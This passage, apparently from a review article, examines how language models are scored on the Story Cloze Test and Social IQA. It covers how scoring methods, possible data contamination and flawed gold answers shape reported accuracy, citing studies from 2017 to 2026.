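OpenAI counted length in tokens for GPT-3, and Meta counted it in characters for its Llama models. A third formula divides the answer's probability by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. The University of Washington team used nearly the same ratio in 2017.

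Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared these formulas on 15 models in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models. The average Social IQA score was 51.5% with the plain sum, 56.2% with the per-token formula, 57.4% with the per-character formula and 53.0% with the ratio. The ratio was much less useful on Social IQA than it had been on the Story Cloze Test.

In options-shown scoring, the model predicts only the letter of an answer, and researchers take the most probable letter as its choice. The letters are equally long, so the scores need no correction for length.

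The two methods can give different results for the same model. In the elevator item, Tracy accidentally presses against Austin, and the question is why. The numbers in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Answer | Probability of each word in turn | Summed score | Score per word | Probability of its letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. get very close to Austin | 0.20, 0.05, 0.50, 0.80, 0.75 | −5.81 | −1.16 | 25% |
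| B. squeeze into the elevator | 0.01, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 | −6.73 | −1.68 | 65% |
| C. get flirty with Austin | 0.20, 0.002, 0.75, 0.80 | −8.33 | −2.08 | 10% |

Answer-likelihood scoring picks A, with or without length correction, while options-shown scoring picks B, the gold answer. B loses under the first method because "squeeze" is an unlikely first word. The model may well assign a high probability to the idea that Tracy was trying to fit in, but that probability is split among many wordings, such as "get inside before the doors closed". Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in the title of their 2021 paper, *Surface Form Competition*. When the options are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to predict the wording.

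### Story Cloze without training

Story Cloze scores were high from the start. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-3 scored 83.2% zero-shot, 84.7% with one solved item in the prompt and 87.7% with 70, compared with the 86.5% that the first GPT reached in 2018 after fine-tuning. Google's PaLM, about three times the size of GPT-3, scored 84.6% zero-shot and 89.0% few-shot in 2022.

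Most of this progress must have come from better models. In 2017 the University of Washington's small language model got only 55% with much the same method, apart from the correction for length. That correction can't explain a gain of 28 points, because right and wrong endings are almost equally long.

Zero-shot scores are also harder to attribute to annotation artifacts. Unless the test items were in its training data, GPT-3 had no way to learn that wrong endings tend to begin with a name. It could still have favoured some right endings for reasons unrelated to the story, for instance if pleasant endings are more common in ordinary text. Scoring the endings without their stories would show how much this helped. GPT-3 may also have learned some of the writers' habits from the 70 solved items, but they added only 4.5 points.

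Answer-likelihood scoring suits the Story Cloze Test because language models learn to predict how text continues, and an ending continues a story. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models both ways on eight other tests. On HellaSwag, where a system picks what happens next in a scene, average zero-shot accuracy was 70.8% with answer-likelihood scoring and 34.4% with the options shown. On CommonsenseQA, which asks ordinary questions, it was 39.7% with answer-likelihood scoring and 69.4% with the options shown. The Story Cloze Test resembles HellaSwag, and Social IQA is closer to CommonsenseQA.

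The advantage on continuation tests seems to shrink as models improve. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on HellaSwag with five solved examples in the prompt. The two scoring methods gave 89.5% and 89.1%. On the Story Cloze Test, the choice of method probably matters little for a strong model but could matter a lot for a weak one.

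Scores are hard to compare when researchers use different methods for different models. *F-Eval* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a task of choosing story endings in a wider set of tests. The researchers scored open models by the probability of the whole text, but asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name an option. Any gap between the two groups on that task therefore partly reflects the difference in scoring method.

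### XStoryCloze

Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues introduced XStoryCloze, a translated version of the Story Cloze Test, in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021). Professional translators turned the 1,871 validation items of v1.0 into ten languages, including Arabic, Basque, Burmese, Hindi and Swahili. The researchers set aside 360 items for training and kept 1,511 for evaluation.

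The test is useful for small and multilingual models because it works with answer-likelihood scoring, so a model doesn't have to follow instructions or handle lettered options. In 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center used it to evaluate Salamandra, a family of models for European languages.

Translation probably removes some of the giveaways in the endings. The string "sn't", for example, disappears in Burmese, but a wrong ending in which somebody hates something is still negative in any language. The translated stories also still describe American life. A model that scores lower in Swahili may be worse at Swahili, or it may have been trained on fewer Swahili texts about that kind of life.

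### The Social IQA puzzle

Very large models did surprisingly badly on Social IQA. LLM Reference's *SocialIQA*, an index of scores from developers' own tables, lists zero-shot scores of 50.6% for DeepMind's Gopher (2021), 51.3% for its Chinchilla (2022) and 50.9% for Meta's Llama 2 34B (2023). Gopher has 280 billion parameters, roughly 800 times as many as BERT-large, which had scored 64.5% after fine-tuning in 2019.

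Corrected for blind guessing, GPT-3's zero-shot Story Cloze score is equivalent to knowing 66% of the items, and Gopher's Social IQA score is equivalent to knowing 26%. Someone might conclude that large language models know how events unfold but not how people think. In 2022, Sap and colleagues argued that such models lacked social intelligence, based partly on a low Social IQA score.

Within a few years, other models were scoring between 75% and 83%. To find out why, researchers had to score the same model both ways. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) did this with 12 models, none of them fine-tuned on the test. The table shows the six that also had a Social IQA score from their developer for comparison.

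| Model | Developer's score | Answer-likelihood | Options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 52.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.7% | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.2% | 51.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 77.9% | 56.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 51.8% | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.7% | 58.3% | 70.0% |

All 12 models scored higher when they were shown the answer options, by 15 points on average. Under answer-likelihood scoring, they all scored between 49% and 59%, the same range as Gopher, Chinchilla and Llama 2 34B before them.

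Developers rarely say which method they used, so Borchmann inferred it from which of his two scores was closer to theirs. The answer is obvious for most of these models, but Gemma 2's reported score is more than four points from either. He didn't test Gopher, Chinchilla or Llama 2 34B. Llama 2 34B comes from the same Meta report as Llama 2 70B, so Meta almost certainly scored both the same way. For DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, answer-likelihood scoring is only the most likely explanation.

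In the developers' scores, Alibaba's Qwen 14B is almost 26 points ahead of Llama 3 70B, a later model five times its size. When both models are scored by the same method, Qwen's lead falls to five or six points.

Meta even seems to have used different scoring methods for the same model. Borchmann concluded that it had switched to showing the answer options for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but not for Social IQA. Llama 3 70B's reported scores were 92.9% on ARC Challenge and 52.2% on Social IQA. When Borchmann showed the options for both, the model scored 91.3% and 72.9%. It still did better on ARC Challenge, but about half of the reported gap came from the scoring method.

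### How much was the model and how much the method?

Accuracy rose 22.6 points, from 50.3% for Llama 65B with answer-likelihood scoring to 72.9% for Llama 3 70B with the options shown. How much of this gain is credited to the better model and how much to the method depends on which change is counted first.

- Changing the method first adds 9.8 points, and changing the model then adds 12.8.
- Changing the model first adds only 0.9 points, and changing the method then adds 21.7.

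The two effects aren't independent. Three generations of Llama models made almost no progress under one method and a great deal under the other, so the method determined whether the improvement was visible. But the method alone didn't produce the higher scores, since the oldest of these models gets only 60.1% even with the options shown.

The model may have become better at understanding social situations, or only at answering lettered questions. Gu and colleagues also scored models both ways, using five solved examples in the prompt and a sample of 1,000 Social IQA development questions.

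| Model | Answer-likelihood | Options shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 46.4% | 33.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 60.1% | 33.9% |
| OLMo-7B | 56.5% | 35.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.9% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 78.9% |

The first three models scored at about the chance level of 33.3% when they had to name a letter. They did much better than chance when each answer was scored separately, so they clearly had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't use the letter format. Gu and colleagues observed one model learning to use this format during pretraining. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance level with the options shown until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, and then began to improve.

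OLMo-7B-0424 is a newer version of OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. On Social IQA, it scored 41 points higher than the older version with the options shown, but slightly lower with answer-likelihood scoring. Learning that much about people would very likely have affected the probabilities of the answers, so much of the gain must have come from learning the multiple-choice format.

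OLMo-7B-0424 probably also had other help. It came within three points of Llama 3 70B on Social IQA and beat it on CommonsenseQA, but was 25 points behind on MMLU. Training on many questions like those in the two commonsense tests could produce this pattern.

Once models can handle lettered options, differences in their skill with the format should matter less. Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B all scored well above chance with both scoring methods. From Llama 2 13B to Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose by 13 points with the options shown but by only 2 with answer-likelihood scoring. Better inference probably accounts for some of the 13-point gain, but we can't tell how much from these results.

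### "Answer-likelihood" is not one method

Llama 3 70B scored 51.2% with answer-likelihood scoring in Borchmann's test and 65.6% in Gu and colleagues' test. The latter test corrected for answer length, but that explains only part of the gap, since the model still scored 59.7% without the correction. Gu and colleagues also put solved examples in the prompt, unlike Borchmann. Such examples can show a model what sort of phrase Social IQA uses as an answer, making the wording easier to predict.

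With the options shown, the two results were closer, at 72.9% and 78.9%. Small differences in the prompt are unlikely to matter much here. On three other tests, Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation, the wording before the answer and some of the solved examples, and the average score across the variants stayed within 1.4 points of the original.

Their standard requires researchers to run both methods and report the better score. This is sensible for a developer who wants to follow a model from early training, when it can't yet answer by letter, to the end, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. The official Social IQA score is 60.1% for Falcon-7B and 65.9% for Llama 2 13B, but Falcon's score is based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer's wording, while Llama's measures how well it picks from a list.

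### Which score is better evidence?

Borchmann argues for showing the model all the answer options together, since some questions can't be answered without them. For example, if a question asks which option has the greatest mass, "puppy" is correct when the alternative is "chicken" but wrong when it is "horse". People who take a test also see all the options, so their scores aren't comparable with those of a model that never saw the options together.

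This argument is especially strong for Social IQA, where many distractors are wrong only because another answer is better. A low score under answer-likelihood scoring is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks social knowledge.

But comparing the answers can also help a model that understands little, for instance if one answer differs from the others in style. Borchmann accepts that comparison may make such patterns easier to exploit, and that a model may favour the first option. The patterns are the greater concern, because a position bias should mostly lower the score when the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Testing the model with the options but without the situation would show how much of a 75% score depends on these patterns.

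The score a model gets when it sees all the answer options seems to be the better of the two as evidence of everyday inference, but it supports only a modest claim. It shows that the model can recognise the best of three explanations, not that it could think of one itself.

### The record up to December 2026

TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) reported that Tencent released the weights of its Hy4 flash models on 18 November 2026, two days after their launch. One of them, Hy4 flash base, is pretrained but has no further training for dialogue, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026). It scores 80.1% zero-shot on Social IQA, in a row of Tencent's model card quoted by LLM Reference. Two of the other four scores in that row are higher, and the best is 82.7%.

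The index doesn't record Tencent's scoring method. The answer options were probably in the prompt, because none of the models that Borchmann or Gu and colleagues tested scored above 66% without them. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which scored 78.0% in 2024.

| Year | Model | Test | Solved examples | Score | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Story Cloze | 0 | 83.2% | Answer-likelihood |
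| 2020 | GPT-3 | Story Cloze | 70 | 87.7% | Answer-likelihood |
| 2021 | Gopher | Social IQA | 0 | 50.6% | Probably answer-likelihood |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | Social IQA | 0 | 51.3% | Probably answer-likelihood |
| 2022 | PaLM | Story Cloze | 0 | 84.6% | Answer-likelihood |
| 2023 | Llama 2 34B | Social IQA | 0 | 50.9% | Probably answer-likelihood |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Social IQA | 5 | 65.6% | Answer-likelihood |
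| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Social IQA | 5 | 78.9% | Options shown |
| 2024 | Phi-3.5-MoE | Social IQA | 5 | 78.0% | Probably options shown |
| 2026 | Hy4 flash base | Social IQA | 0 | 80.1% | Probably options shown |

Hy4 flash base still scores below the human baseline and below the 83.2% that UNICORN reached in 2021 after fine-tuning. The gap with UNICORN is weak evidence about which model is better at interpreting social situations, because fine-tuning also let UNICORN learn the voters' preferences.

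Social IQA is now used mainly to test base models, the pretrained models that developers later turn into assistants. Gu and colleagues explain that multiple-choice tests give useful results early in training, when tasks such as coding or writing out an answer reveal little. Social IQA is one of the ten tests in their standard, which the Allen Institute for AI followed in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). IBM also reported a Social IQA score in 2024, 67.8% for its Granite 3 8B base model.

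The original Story Cloze Test has largely dropped out of such lists, and it isn't among the ten. OpenAI used it for the first GPT and GPT-3, but neither Story Cloze nor Social IQA appears in the main results table of its 2023 GPT-4 report. Google used Story Cloze for PaLM but Social IQA for its Gemma models. The 11 Social IQA entries in LLM Reference include none from OpenAI or Anthropic, and none between the 2024 models and Hy4 flash base. The index is incomplete, since it also leaves out OLMo 2, but its entries are consistent with most developers of leading models no longer using Social IQA to advertise their models.

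## 2022 to 2025: whether models use the situation and track the right person

### Gopher without the situation

A model that has never trained on Social IQA may pick the right answer because it is the most likely phrase of the three, regardless of the situation. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens with DeepMind's Gopher and five smaller models of the same design. They turned each question into the start of a sentence, so that "How would you describe Tracy?" became "Tracy is". They then scored each answer twice, normalising for length, once after the situation and question (full input) and once without them (answers only). If the answers contain no clue, Gopher should do no better than guessing in the answers-only test. The last column of the table shows how much of Gopher's advantage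 over guessing remained in that test.

| Test | Guessing | Answers only | Full input | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 18% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 4% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 59% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 76% |

Given only the answers on Social IQA, Gopher got about 58 more of the 1,954 questions right than it would have by guessing. BERT-large had reached 45.5% from the answers alone after fine-tuning. It could learn the writers' habits from the training questions, while Gopher could use only what it had learned about which phrases are common in general. Most of the clues in Social IQA's answers therefore seem to be specific to the test, and a model has to train on it to find them.

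Larger models did not get better at guessing from the answers alone either. From the smallest model (44 million parameters) to Gopher (280 billion), the answer-only score stayed between 35.5% and 36.9%, while the full-input score rose from 42.0% to 50.2%. On HellaSwag, the answer-only score more than doubled over the same range. So the modest gains on Social IQA came from better use of the text.

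Hoffmann and colleagues hid the situation and the question together, so it is less clear which of them helped. A sentence that begins "Sydney felt" should end with a feeling, and a model can use that without knowing what happened to Sydney. In one item that all six models answered correctly, Sydney takes the trash to the family farm and sets it on fire. The choices for how Sydney would feel are "feeling strong", "burning down" and "upset because the fire has gotten out of control". The last is the gold answer, though the situation never mentions a fire out of control. A model could reach it by rejecting "burning down" as ungrammatical and preferring the longest answer. Scoring per token tends to favour longer answers, though length helps little across the whole test.

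With 64 solved questions in the prompt, Gopher's full-input score rose to 57.5%, a much larger gain than on HellaSwag or PIQA. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to the unnatural wording of Social IQA, whose answers were harder for Gopher to predict than those of the other tests. But 64 examples might also reveal some of the writers' habits, and the answer-only test included no examples.

We also can't tell from the 36.3% what a model could do if it saw all three answers together. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, showed models all the options together on HellaSwag, but not on Social IQA or the Story Cloze Test. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B chose correctly 92% of the time with the context and about 70% without it, and OLMo 2 32B did so 86% and 50% of the time. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, many of them nonsensical, so we can't assume that Social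 IQA's correct answers are as easy to pick out without the context.

Chizhov and colleagues also report that, on average, 68% of predictions stayed the same without the context, and conclude that the context plays no decisive role in those cases. That conclusion is too strong. With accuracies of 92% and 70%, Qwen would give the same right answer both times on 64% of the items even if its results with and without the context were independent. The actual figure was 67%, only slightly higher.

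The GPT-3 paper reports a zero-shot score of 83.2% on the Story Cloze Test, but no score for GPT-3 when given only the endings. Hoffmann and colleagues criticise this paper, among others, for leaving out such comparisons. A BERT-based system scored 80.6% from the endings alone, but this is a poor substitute because that system had trained on the test's own endings.

### GPT-3 and the other person

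To use the situation, a model must also distinguish the people in it. In 2022 Sap and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-3 on all 1,954 development questions, using answer-likelihood scoring and between 0 and 35 solved examples in the prompt. The examples always asked for the same kind of inference as the question. For instance, a question about what someone needed to do beforehand followed other questions about needs.

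The largest model scored at most 55%, more than 30 points below people. Going from 10 examples to 35 added only one point, and the smaller models were not far behind the largest. Sap and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 lacked social intelligence and that making models bigger was probably not the best remedy.

GPT-3 had the most trouble with questions about what people needed to do before an event. It did better on questions about motives and about what would happen to the main actor. Scoring answers by their likelihood may be partly responsible, since a language model predicts what comes next, and many wrong answers to questions about needs are things people would do next.

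GPT-3 was also 5 to 15 points more accurate on questions about the main actor than on questions about other people. In one example, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's kids over the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which suits Aubrey. The gold answer is to let Aubrey know they are appreciated.

Sap and colleagues explain the gap with centering theory, the linguistic theory that a text mostly focuses on one person at a time. A model trained on such texts is exposed to much more about the main character's feelings than about anyone else's. Writers also tend to refer to the main character by pronoun and to others by name, so a model may not learn to work out who "they" refers to when several people are present. Sap and colleagues also describe two broader obstacles: writers leave out what their readers already know,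 and finished texts don't show how a listener reacts, which is how people learn whether others have understood them.

This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. Testing it would have required training models on different kinds of text. The two groups of questions also differ in topic, not just in the person they are about. Only the main actor gets questions about motives, needs and character, which include both the hardest questions for GPT-3 and some of the easiest. A fairer comparison between the main actor and other people would look at questions about feelings and questions about wants separately.

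Questions about other people may be harder to answer. In one item, Robin plays a hero who fights an angry villain in the school play, and the question is how others would feel afterwards. The choices are "sorry for the villain", "hopeful that Robin will succeed" and "like Robin should lose". A reader has to decide whether the others are the audience, the rest of the cast or the characters in the play. If people also did worse on such questions, the difficulty of the questions would explain part of GPT-3's gap.

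### The 400 questions

In March 2023 Sap and colleagues added results for newer OpenAI models, tested on a random sample of 400 questions with no solved examples. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) reports the same scores for the three newest models with the answer options shown. Sap co-authored that paper, so these are probably the same runs rather than an independent replication. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.

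| Model | Answer-likelihood | Options shown | Options shown, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45% | No better than guessing | – |
| text-davinci-002 | 53% | 19% | – |
| text-davinci-003 | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 67% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | – | 79% | 72% |

The two davinci models are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The first column has gaps for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not let outsiders see their answer probabilities.

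Random guessing would score 33%, so text-davinci-002, at 19%, must often have failed to name an option at all. Shapira and colleagues mention that some models did not keep to the requested format. They also argue that a model with a real grasp of other minds should do well however researchers ask the questions. That is a sensible requirement for calling an ability robust, but the 19% score shows that a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to other minds.

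GPT-4 scored seven points lower when it had to reason before answering. The scores are consistent with two explanations. GPT-4 might have memorized some answers and then abandoned them after reasoning, or it might have found good arguments for a distractor that most voters had ranked second.

GPT-4 still did worse on questions about other people, scoring 74.5% against 79% overall. Sap and colleagues put the gap between these and the main-character questions at seven points. If the 400-question sample had the same mix as the full development set, only about 111 questions were about other people, and the margin of error on a seven-point gap would be about nine points. On the same assumption, Shapira and colleagues' lowest figure for GPT-4, 61% on what will happen to others, would be based on about 24 questions. All the models did worse on questions about other people, but they all answered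 the same 400 questions, so a few unusually hard ones about other people could have lowered every model's score. The evidence for a gap is much stronger for GPT-3, which answered the full set.

### Had the models seen the answers?

Social IQA's public development questions are part of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Because OpenAI found some BIG-Bench data in GPT-4's training data, Sap and colleagues refused to draw any conclusion from the model's near-human score.

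Exposure is therefore likely, but it doesn't tell us how many points it added. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and has an accuracy of *a* on the rest. Its score is then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

A model that scores 79% could have memorised none of the answers. It could also have memorised 30% of them and answered 70% of the other questions correctly, or memorised almost half and answered 60% of the rest correctly. The fact that the questions are public does not show which of these happened.

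Shapira and colleagues noticed that, across six tests of social reasoning, the best scores tended to be higher on older tests. The best score was 96% on a test from 2016 and 79% on Social IQA. On a 2023 test about tactless remarks, no model answered every question correctly for more than 30% of the stories. They suggest either that models have had more opportunities to train on the older tests, or that researchers make new tests harder because models have improved. The six tests differ in format and chance level, so comparing their scores can't separate the two explanations.

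Shapira and colleagues also tested for memorisation more directly. A model that had memorised the public answers should do better on the public questions than on the hidden test set. They drew 11 random sets of 100 questions from each, gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found no significant difference. They call the result inconclusive.

Even so, with samples this large, a boost of ten points would almost certainly have shown up, while one of less than about four points could easily have gone unnoticed. The hidden questions also seem slightly harder, since both people and BERT-large had scored a little lower on them in 2019, so even a small advantage on the public questions would not have proved memorisation. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison could miss learning from the training questions, which are also public. A model that had learned from those could do better on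 public and hidden questions alike, much as a fine-tuned model does.

Chizhov and colleagues also use HellaSwag results to argue against memorisation. A model that had memorised the correct answers should be right whether or not it sees the context. Pythia 1B, a small model, gave the same wrong answer with and without the context on 39% of the items, and the same right answer on only 32%. The argument is weaker for more capable models such as Qwen 2.5 32B, which repeated a wrong answer on just 3% of the items when shown the options.

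Gopher's score of about 50% on Social IQA is the clearest case where memorised answers probably contributed little, because its developers removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the tests.

The answers to the original Story Cloze items are public too, so the same doubt applies to every large model's score on them. The test half of Story Cloze v1.5 is hidden, so the equivalent check would be to compare a model's accuracy on that half with its accuracy on the validation half.

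### Why GPT-3 scored only 55%

Sap and colleagues attributed GPT-3's low score to weak social inference. The score could also have resulted from the way they questioned the model or from the questions themselves.

Text-davinci-003 gained 13 points when it was shown the options and reasoned before answering, so the method clearly matters. Sap and colleagues had tried several prompt formats for GPT-3 and found little difference, but all of them scored the wording of each answer separately. In Borchmann's tests, even much stronger models stayed below 60% when scored that way, so GPT-3 could have scored 55% even if it could usually recognise the best answer. We don't know whether it could, because GPT-3 was unable to use lettered options.

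Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier attempts to supply the missing knowledge. Other researchers had raised GPT-2's score on Social IQA from 41.1% to 47.5% by adding facts from COMET, a program that generates commonsense inferences. Hoffmann and colleagues got 46.7% from GPT-2 without added facts, by choosing a better prompt and scoring formula. When they added facts from ATOMIC, the database behind Social IQA, to the prompts of their own 7-billion-parameter model, its score fell from 48.5% to 47.5%. Either they added the wrong facts, or a lack of facts was not limiting the model's score.

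They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of model size. Extending that line suggested that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times as many as Gopher, to match people on Social IQA. Llama 3 70B, a quarter of Gopher's size, has since scored 78.9% with five examples and the answer options in the prompt. The forecast depended on the models' training and the scoring method staying the same, but both have changed.

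These later scores count against the strong claim that models trained on ordinary text can't learn to answer such questions, but they don't show that the models keep track of what each person knows. Sap and colleagues also used ToMi, a test with computer-generated stories in which somebody may leave the room before an object is moved. On questions about where a person thinks the object is, GPT-3 reached 60% at best and GPT-4 got 59%, while guessing gives 50%. GPT-4's large gain on Social IQA did not extend to these questions.

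Shapira and colleagues altered classic stories of this kind. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on the originals, in which a person doesn't see an object being moved and should look for it in the old place. It was right 0% of the time when the containers were transparent and the person could see where the object was. GPT-4 seems to have memorised the pattern of the original stories. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, disagree about what went wrong. They found that GPT-4 made fewer such errors once the story said that the person could see through the container, and concluded that it had misjudged what the person could see, not what follows from seeing it. These results are for a model from March 2023, which much stronger models have since replaced.

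According to Gandhi and colleagues, Social IQA lacks altered versions of its stories. In their own test, BigToM, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. One version says that Noor sees the swap and the other says that she doesn't, which changes the right answer about what she believes. A model that ignores that sentence must get one version wrong. Without such pairs, a wrong answer on Social IQA doesn't show what the model missed.

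They also call many Social IQA items ambiguous. In one, Lee tries to remain calm when nobody answers the phone call, and the question is what Lee needs to do before this. The gold answer is "pick up the phone", which makes sense only if the reader assumes Lee picked it up to make the call. "Try again" is wrong only if this was Lee's first attempt. People who rated 50 random Social IQA items gave them lower marks than BigToM items, which GPT-4 wrote from the researchers' template. The ratings support the complaint but don't show how many gold answers are wrong.

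Ambiguity can't account for most of GPT-3's deficit, because people answered the same kind of questions and scored 84% to 87%. It better explains why GPT-4 and later untrained models have stayed near 80%. At that level, a few hundred doubtful questions in the development set could hide the difference between a model that misreads people and one that disagrees with the voters.

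## 2024 to 2026: people re-examine the answers

Two teams have tried to find out how many of Social IQA's questions are doubtful. Palta and colleagues had crowd workers rate the answers to a small sample, while Mousavi and colleagues read the whole development set themselves.

### Rating each answer alone

Palta and colleagues drew 125 questions at random from the development set. They showed each worker a situation, a question and one of the three answers, and asked how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer, and nobody rated two answers to the same question. If the gold answer is the best, it should get the highest average rating.

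It didn't in 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%). One of these "plausibly problematic" questions is how Ash will feel after failing a test and redeeming themselves by retaking it.

| Answer | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average, but it isn't the gold answer. Someone who does well on a second attempt could easily feel all three at once. To choose one, a reader has to assume a detail that isn't given, such as that Ash had been dreading another failure or had studied hard.

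The ratings don't firmly establish that "proud" is the best answer either. Without the single 2, "relieved" would average 4.75, almost the same as "proud". Close calls like this seem to be common. Over all 125 questions, gold answers averaged 3.86 and top-rated answers 3.98. The whole 0.12 gap comes from the 22.4% of questions where the two differ, so on those questions the gold answer was about half a point behind. That is less than the 0.6 by which an average changes when one rater gives a 2 instead of a 5.

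The 22.4% is therefore not an estimate of how many gold answers are wrong. A second experiment gives better evidence. Palta and colleagues showed five new people all three answers together and asked them to choose the best one. If the winner led by fewer than two votes, they added five more people. The majority chose the gold answer in over 87% of cases, so the new voters contradicted it on at most 16 of the 125 questions.

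Palta and colleagues argue that an answer's plausibility shouldn't depend on the other options. But test-takers must choose the best answer, and people who compare "proud" with "relieved" may notice a small difference that wouldn't show up if different people rated each answer separately. Votes are therefore better for checking whether the gold answer is best, and ratings for checking whether it is the only good one.

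The researchers then read the 28 problematic questions and 28 of the others. In the first group they mostly found ambiguity or answers that didn't fit the question, as in the item about Jesse's haircut. Most questions in the second group had no prominent fault. They also compared how often people and nine language models chose the gold answer in each group.

| | Problematic questions | Other questions |
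|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% |

The prompts used ten questions as solved examples. The percentages are consistent with 26 of the remaining 115 questions being problematic. On that count, GPT-4 made 12 of its 21 errors on the problematic questions, which were less than a quarter of those tested. Yi 34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, did as well as people on the unproblematic questions.

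Some of the drop comes from how the researchers selected the questions. They chose questions where the ratings disagreed with the gold answer, so a model that agreed perfectly with the ratings would score 0% on them. The reason models dropped further than people is less clear. The human figures appear to be for majority votes, which cancel out individual mistakes, whereas each model answered alone. There are also only 26 problematic questions, so each one changes a score by almost four percentage points.

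### 576 flagged questions

Mousavi and colleagues checked all 1,954 development questions. Two researchers reviewed each one, using guidelines from a senior colleague who supervised the work. They flagged 576 questions, or 29.5%, and sorted the flaws into three classes.

| Class | Questions | Typical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 85 | Duplicate questions, repeated answers, missing text, bad grammar |
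| Semantic | 361 | Actions assigned to the wrong person, an impossible order of events, unclear references, too little information to choose |
| Pragmatic | 130 | Answers that don't match how people normally feel or behave, or that sound unnatural in the situation |

A flawed question can still have a correct gold answer. A question with a grammatical mistake may still have one obvious answer, and a duplicate is just counted twice. A vague question is more damaging because two answers may be equally good. Semantic flaws, which include vagueness, make up 63% of the total.

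The team gave five models the questions with numbered options and asked for only the number of the best answer. The table shows the models' scores on the full set and on the 1,378 questions the team kept. The last two columns are calculated from those rounded scores.

| Model | All questions | Kept questions | Flagged questions | Share of errors on flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 56% | 63% | 39% | 41% |
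| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% | 63% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% | 72% |

OpenAI's o1 scored 80% on all 1,954 questions, or about 1,563 right answers, and 92% on the 1,378 kept questions, or about 1,268. It therefore got about 295 of the 576 flagged questions right, or about half. It made about 391 errors in total and about 110 on the kept questions, so roughly 70% of its errors were on flagged ones. Because the scores are rounded, the share of flagged questions it got right could be off by about three points either way, and the share of its errors on flagged questions by slightly less.

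From GPT-3 to o1, accuracy rose 29 points on the kept questions but only 12 on the flagged ones. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors reflects problems with the questions.

### What the cleaned scores say about inference

Mousavi and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign of how sensitive models are to flawed data, not of better reasoning. Deleting questions doesn't make a model better at reasoning. But we would also expect these results from a model that does work out the situations, because it would do well on clear questions and poorly on questions without a clear answer.

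A program that relied only on the style of the answers would have less reason to fail on flawed questions. An impossible order of events in the situation, for example, doesn't change which answer sounds most pleasant. The models' errors are concentrated on flagged questions, which is mild evidence that the models use the situation.

This evidence is weaker because the researchers used the models as "diagnostic tools", looking for flaws where a model seemed to lose points despite valid reasoning. If the reviewers knew which questions the models had missed, they may have looked harder for faults in those, which would make the cleaned scores too high. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the raters in Palta and colleagues' study judged the answers independently of any model, and models still did much worse on the questions selected using those ratings.

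The flagged questions also help with the problem of memorised answers, which earlier comparisons of public and hidden questions had left open. A model that had memorised the gold answers could give them whether or not a question made sense. Suppose o1 guessed blindly on every flagged question it hadn't memorised. To score 51%, it would need to have memorised a share of

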